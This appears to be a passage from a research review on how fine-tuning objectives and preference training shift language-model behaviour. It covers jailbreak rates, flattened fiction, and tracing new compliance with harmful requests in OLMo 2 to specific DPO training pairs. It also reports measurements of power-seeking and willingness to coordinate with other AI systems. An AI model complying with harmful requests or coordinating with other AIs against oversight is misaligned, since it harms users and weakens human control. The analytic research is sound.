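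Across the trained models and checkpoints, changes in these distances correlated with changes in behaviour. The correlation was −0.95 for power-seeking, +0.81 for refusal and +0.57 for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, which was the weakest of the seven correlations. Most are stronger than the −0.546 Messenger found between separation and compliance across 14 different models. Comparing versions of the same few models probably helps, because it removes differences between model families that are unrelated to safety training.

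The correlation for refusal is more informative than the higher one for power-seeking. For power-seeking, the behavioural test scores the model's preference between two given answers. The researchers used a similar contrast between choices to find the direction, so the two measures were likely to agree. For refusal, they measured activations on prompts and compared them with refusals in the generated responses. The 95% interval for the refusal correlation is 0.54 to 0.92, but it may be too narrow because successive checkpoints from one training run are not independent.

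These distances could warn a developer that something has changed, but could not replace a behavioural test. The correlation is positive for some concepts and negative for others, so a developer would not know what a falling ratio means without testing behaviour. The activations also sometimes kept moving away from the original model while behaviour partly recovered, so a model that has nearly regained its old behaviour can be further from the original internally than an earlier, worse-behaved checkpoint.

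### Six ways to fine-tune the same model

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared a KL penalty with five other training objectives. They fine-tuned instruct models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and tested them with five kinds of jailbreak. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The objectives were:

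- ordinary supervised fine-tuning
- DPO
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning
- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a "safe" or "unsafe" label in front of each example
- inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model links such behaviour to being asked for it
- supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty

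The paper concludes that the training objective hardly matters when the training set is small. With hundreds of thousands of training tokens, supervised fine-tuning and DPO made models easier to jailbreak, while ORPO and the KL penalty limited this effect.

The average results for Llama 3.1 8B support only part of this. After training on mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the KL penalty, more than with any other objective. The rate was 8.5% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 6.8% for ORPO, with margins of error between 1.0 and 1.6 points. On the other three subjects, every objective had a rate between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. Averaging over all training set sizes could hide differences that appear only in the largest sets, but those differences would have to be large to outweigh the KL result, which is in the opposite direction.

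The KL penalty did poorly on jailbreaks but much better on a personality test, so testing personality alone would have missed the jailbreak problem. With the most training, both supervised fine-tuning and inoculation prompting made the model more likely to agree with Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic statements. Models trained with the KL penalty or ORPO showed no measurable change.

The weight of the KL penalty was only 0.001, a fiftieth of the smallest value that Elcock and colleagues tried. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but such a small weight may have constrained the model very little. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not report a divergence that would show whether it did. Their formula subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward divergence, but this is probably a misprint because the text describes a penalty.

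ORPO's advantage may not come from its objective alone. ORPO and DPO used pairs of safe and unsafe responses, which provided information about safety that ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacked. ORPO could also reduce accuracy. With 800,000 training tokens, models trained with ORPO solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, while jailbreaks succeeded in 8.7% of cases, compared with 9.3%.

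### Less conflict in fiction

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results on fiction in *Narrative Flattening*. They studied OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers publish each stage of training. They had the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning each continue the openings of 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 stories from writing workshops and 100 from a public website. They then compared the continuations with the rest of the original stories.

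A classifier assigned an emotion to every sentence. For the *New Yorker* stories, the approximate shares were:

| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Post-training took the model from writing far more conflict than the human authors to writing far less than they did. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after supervised fine-tuning, so not every emotion declined.

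Li and colleagues write that the final model ended up further from the human writers than the base model had been. In percentage points, however, their figures put the final model closer for two of the three emotions. The base model's share of conflict was 27 points above the human level, and the final model's was 12.5 points below it. For surprise and curiosity, the gap was 12 points for the base model and 8 for the final model. For neutral sentences, it was 16 points for both. Their claim holds for conflict if the gap is measured as a ratio, since the base model wrote 2.4 times as much conflict as the human writers, and they wrote 2.7 times as much as the final model.

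The overshoot may also be specific to OLMo, where the combined share of conflict and surprise ended at about 20%, compared with 41% for the human authors. In three other families, post-training brought the share closer to the human level. It fell from 68% to 39% in Qwen2.5-32B, from 68% to 35% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 55% to 33% in Gemma 3 12B.

The study did not score violence or sexual content. The fall in conflict makes it plausible that the final model writes less violence when it continues an ordinary story, but conflict is an imperfect measure of violence because a quarrel over a will may count as conflict and a murder that the narrator reports calmly may count as neutral.

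### Less variety in fiction

Li and colleagues measured variety in theme and style separately. For themes, they converted each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the distance from each sentence to the next. These distances are less even in a story that stays on one subject and then changes abruptly than in one that moves on steadily. They measured this unevenness as the standard deviation of the distances divided by their mean. For style, they used vectors designed to reflect how a text is written rather than what it is about, and measured how much these varied across stories.

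| *New Yorker* stories | Human authors | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variety of style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO accounted for nearly all of the narrowing, and the final round of reinforcement learning added almost nothing. The first fall in stylistic variety, from 6.03 to 0.84, is hard to interpret because the prompt format changed along with the training. The base model received only the opening of a story, while the later versions received an instruction in chat format to continue it. The further fall from 0.84 to 0.49 can't be due to this change, because both versions used the chat format.

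How often a concept appears and how varied its treatment is can change independently. Suppose a model writes ten murder mysteries, each with a different method and motive. If training makes it write ten stories about poisonings over an inheritance, every story still contains a murder, so a judge's violence ratings would not change. If training instead makes it write five mysteries as varied as before and five nonviolent comedies, violence is half as common but its treatment is no less varied.

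The share of sentences that show conflict also determines how much the conflict labels vary. If that share is *p*, the standard deviation of the yes-or-no label is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is 0.50 for the base model's 47% and 0.26 for the final model's 7.5%, so the labels vary less just because conflict is rarer. Testing whether a model treats conflict in fewer ways would require comparing only the passages that contain it. The style measure avoids much of this problem because it is meant to ignore content.

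Post-training also made the model less sensitive to what it was continuing. The combined share of conflict and surprise differed by 17.8 points between the three collections in the human authors' text, but by only 3.3 points in the final model's continuations. The final model therefore wrote about 21 points less of these emotions than the human authors did for *New Yorker* stories, but only 6 or 7 points less for the other two collections. A researcher who used only the public website's stories would have found a much smaller gap.

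Some of this flatness was present before post-training. The base model's themes were already 8% more even than the human authors', and the difference after post-training was 22%. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) examined 24 stylistic habits, such as starting sentences with "However", in 13 models. On average, 20 of the 24 departed from their baseline frequency by more than 10%, and instruction-tuned models stayed no closer to the baseline than base models did.

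The effect of post-training may be larger in newer models than in the models researchers have studied most. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models' behaviour with people's in experiments on reasoning, language and other subjects. The gap between base and post-trained versions had an average effect size of 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These experiments did not involve fiction or harmful requests, so they only give reason for caution in applying results from older models to newer ones.

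### Tracing new compliance to training examples

Researchers have to look at the training data to explain why a behaviour changed. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did this for OLMo 2 7B, which became more willing to help with certain harmful requests during DPO. The change appeared when a harmful request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Without that instruction, the model refused both before and after DPO, so an ordinary refusal test could easily have missed the change. The effect was stronger in the 32B version.

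The data for DPO consisted of 378,000 prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected response. To find the pairs responsible, the researchers used activations from the model as it stood before DPO:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. For each one, they subtracted the average activation on the refusal from the average activation on the answer. The mean of these differences is a vector that represents the new behaviour.
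2. For each training pair, they subtracted the average activation on the rejected response from that on the accepted one.
3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The top five prompts were all requests for creative writing with crude humour, mockery or sexual content. Training on such fiction and jokes may have made the model more willing to help with very different requests, such as spreading false information. Many of the high-ranking prompts also contained detailed instructions on tone and format, which may be why a formatting instruction later triggered compliance.

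The researchers edited the data and repeated the training to test whether these pairs caused the change, which similarity alone would not show. They measured the results on 120 other harmful requests from real conversations.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs (8%) | 63% |
| Swap accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
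| Remove data from 4 of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not harm the model's performance in mathematics or instruction following, or make it refuse more harmless requests. This is strong evidence that the pairs caused much of the new compliance. Goodfire takes the larger effect of swapping as a sign that many pairs were mislabeled. But swapping also adds 30,000 examples that teach refusal, so it would probably reduce compliance more than removal even if every label had been deliberate.

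The labels were inconsistent. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied, even though some of the requests were much like those in the highest-ranked pairs. The developers may never have decided whether the model should write crude or sexual fiction, leaving its compliance with more dangerous requests to depend on the balance of conflicting examples.

### Predicting what a preference dataset teaches

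A developer would rather find such examples before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, developed a method for this, starting from a known result about training with a KL penalty. If *r* is the reward and β the weight of the penalty, the model that best balances the two is

P(*y* | *x*) ∝ Q(*y* | *x*) × *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

where Q is the reference model and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and the reward is one point higher for complying than for refusing. With β = 1, the odds of complying rise by a factor of *e* and the rate becomes 23%. With β = 0.5, they rise by a factor of *e*² and the rate becomes 45%.

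In practice a reward combines many concepts, such as politeness, length and willingness to help. If their contributions simply add up, dividing by β scales all of them equally. A stronger KL penalty therefore weakens the effect of every concept in the reward, wanted or unwanted. To weaken only one, a developer can change the reward itself:

new reward = *r* − λ × *s*

where *s* is a score for the unwanted concept, such as the activity of a sparse autoencoder feature, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

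Bhalla and colleagues compared the features active on accepted and rejected responses to find out which concepts a dataset rewards. They grouped related features and predicted that the groups more common in accepted responses would become more common after training. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, a public dataset from the OLMo project. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group changed during DPO. When they made separate predictions for particular kinds of prompt, the figure fell to 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for other prompts.

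The features also indicated that Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests. Bhalla and colleagues confirmed this in four models (7 to 70 billion parameters), all of which refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO seems to have made them more willing to answer in general. Of the methods, changing the reward most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

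These results extend the finding on compliance to models well above the usual 8 billion parameters. Both studies come from Goodfire researchers and use preference data from the OLMo project, so these results are not independent confirmation that DPO weakens refusals. DPO can strengthen refusals when it uses other data, as in the safety training described in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*.

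Correcting one concept can also change others. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit at a time, such as bold type, tables or emoji, and usually reduced the others as well. The assumption that concepts' contributions to the reward add up holds poorly when the concepts are this closely related. A developer who removes one concept therefore has to measure the related ones too.

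The method also produced the only result on objectionable fiction in these studies. One group of prompts in Dolci asked for fiction on taboo or illicit subjects, and the features suggested that training would make the model write more of what they requested. GPT-5.5 rated the model's responses to similar new prompts for questionable content on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rating rose after DPO. Filtering out the examples that matched certain text patterns did not prevent the rise. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger set of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, which may have taught the model to write this kind of fiction before DPO.

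The rating combines sexual content with other taboo subjects, and it combines a model's willingness to write such stories with how explicitly it writes them. The result is consistent with the fall in conflict that Li and colleagues found. They asked a different model to continue published stories, most of them literary, and none of their prompts asked for anything objectionable. Post-training could easily make a model's fiction milder by default and the model more willing to write objectionable fiction when a user asks for it.
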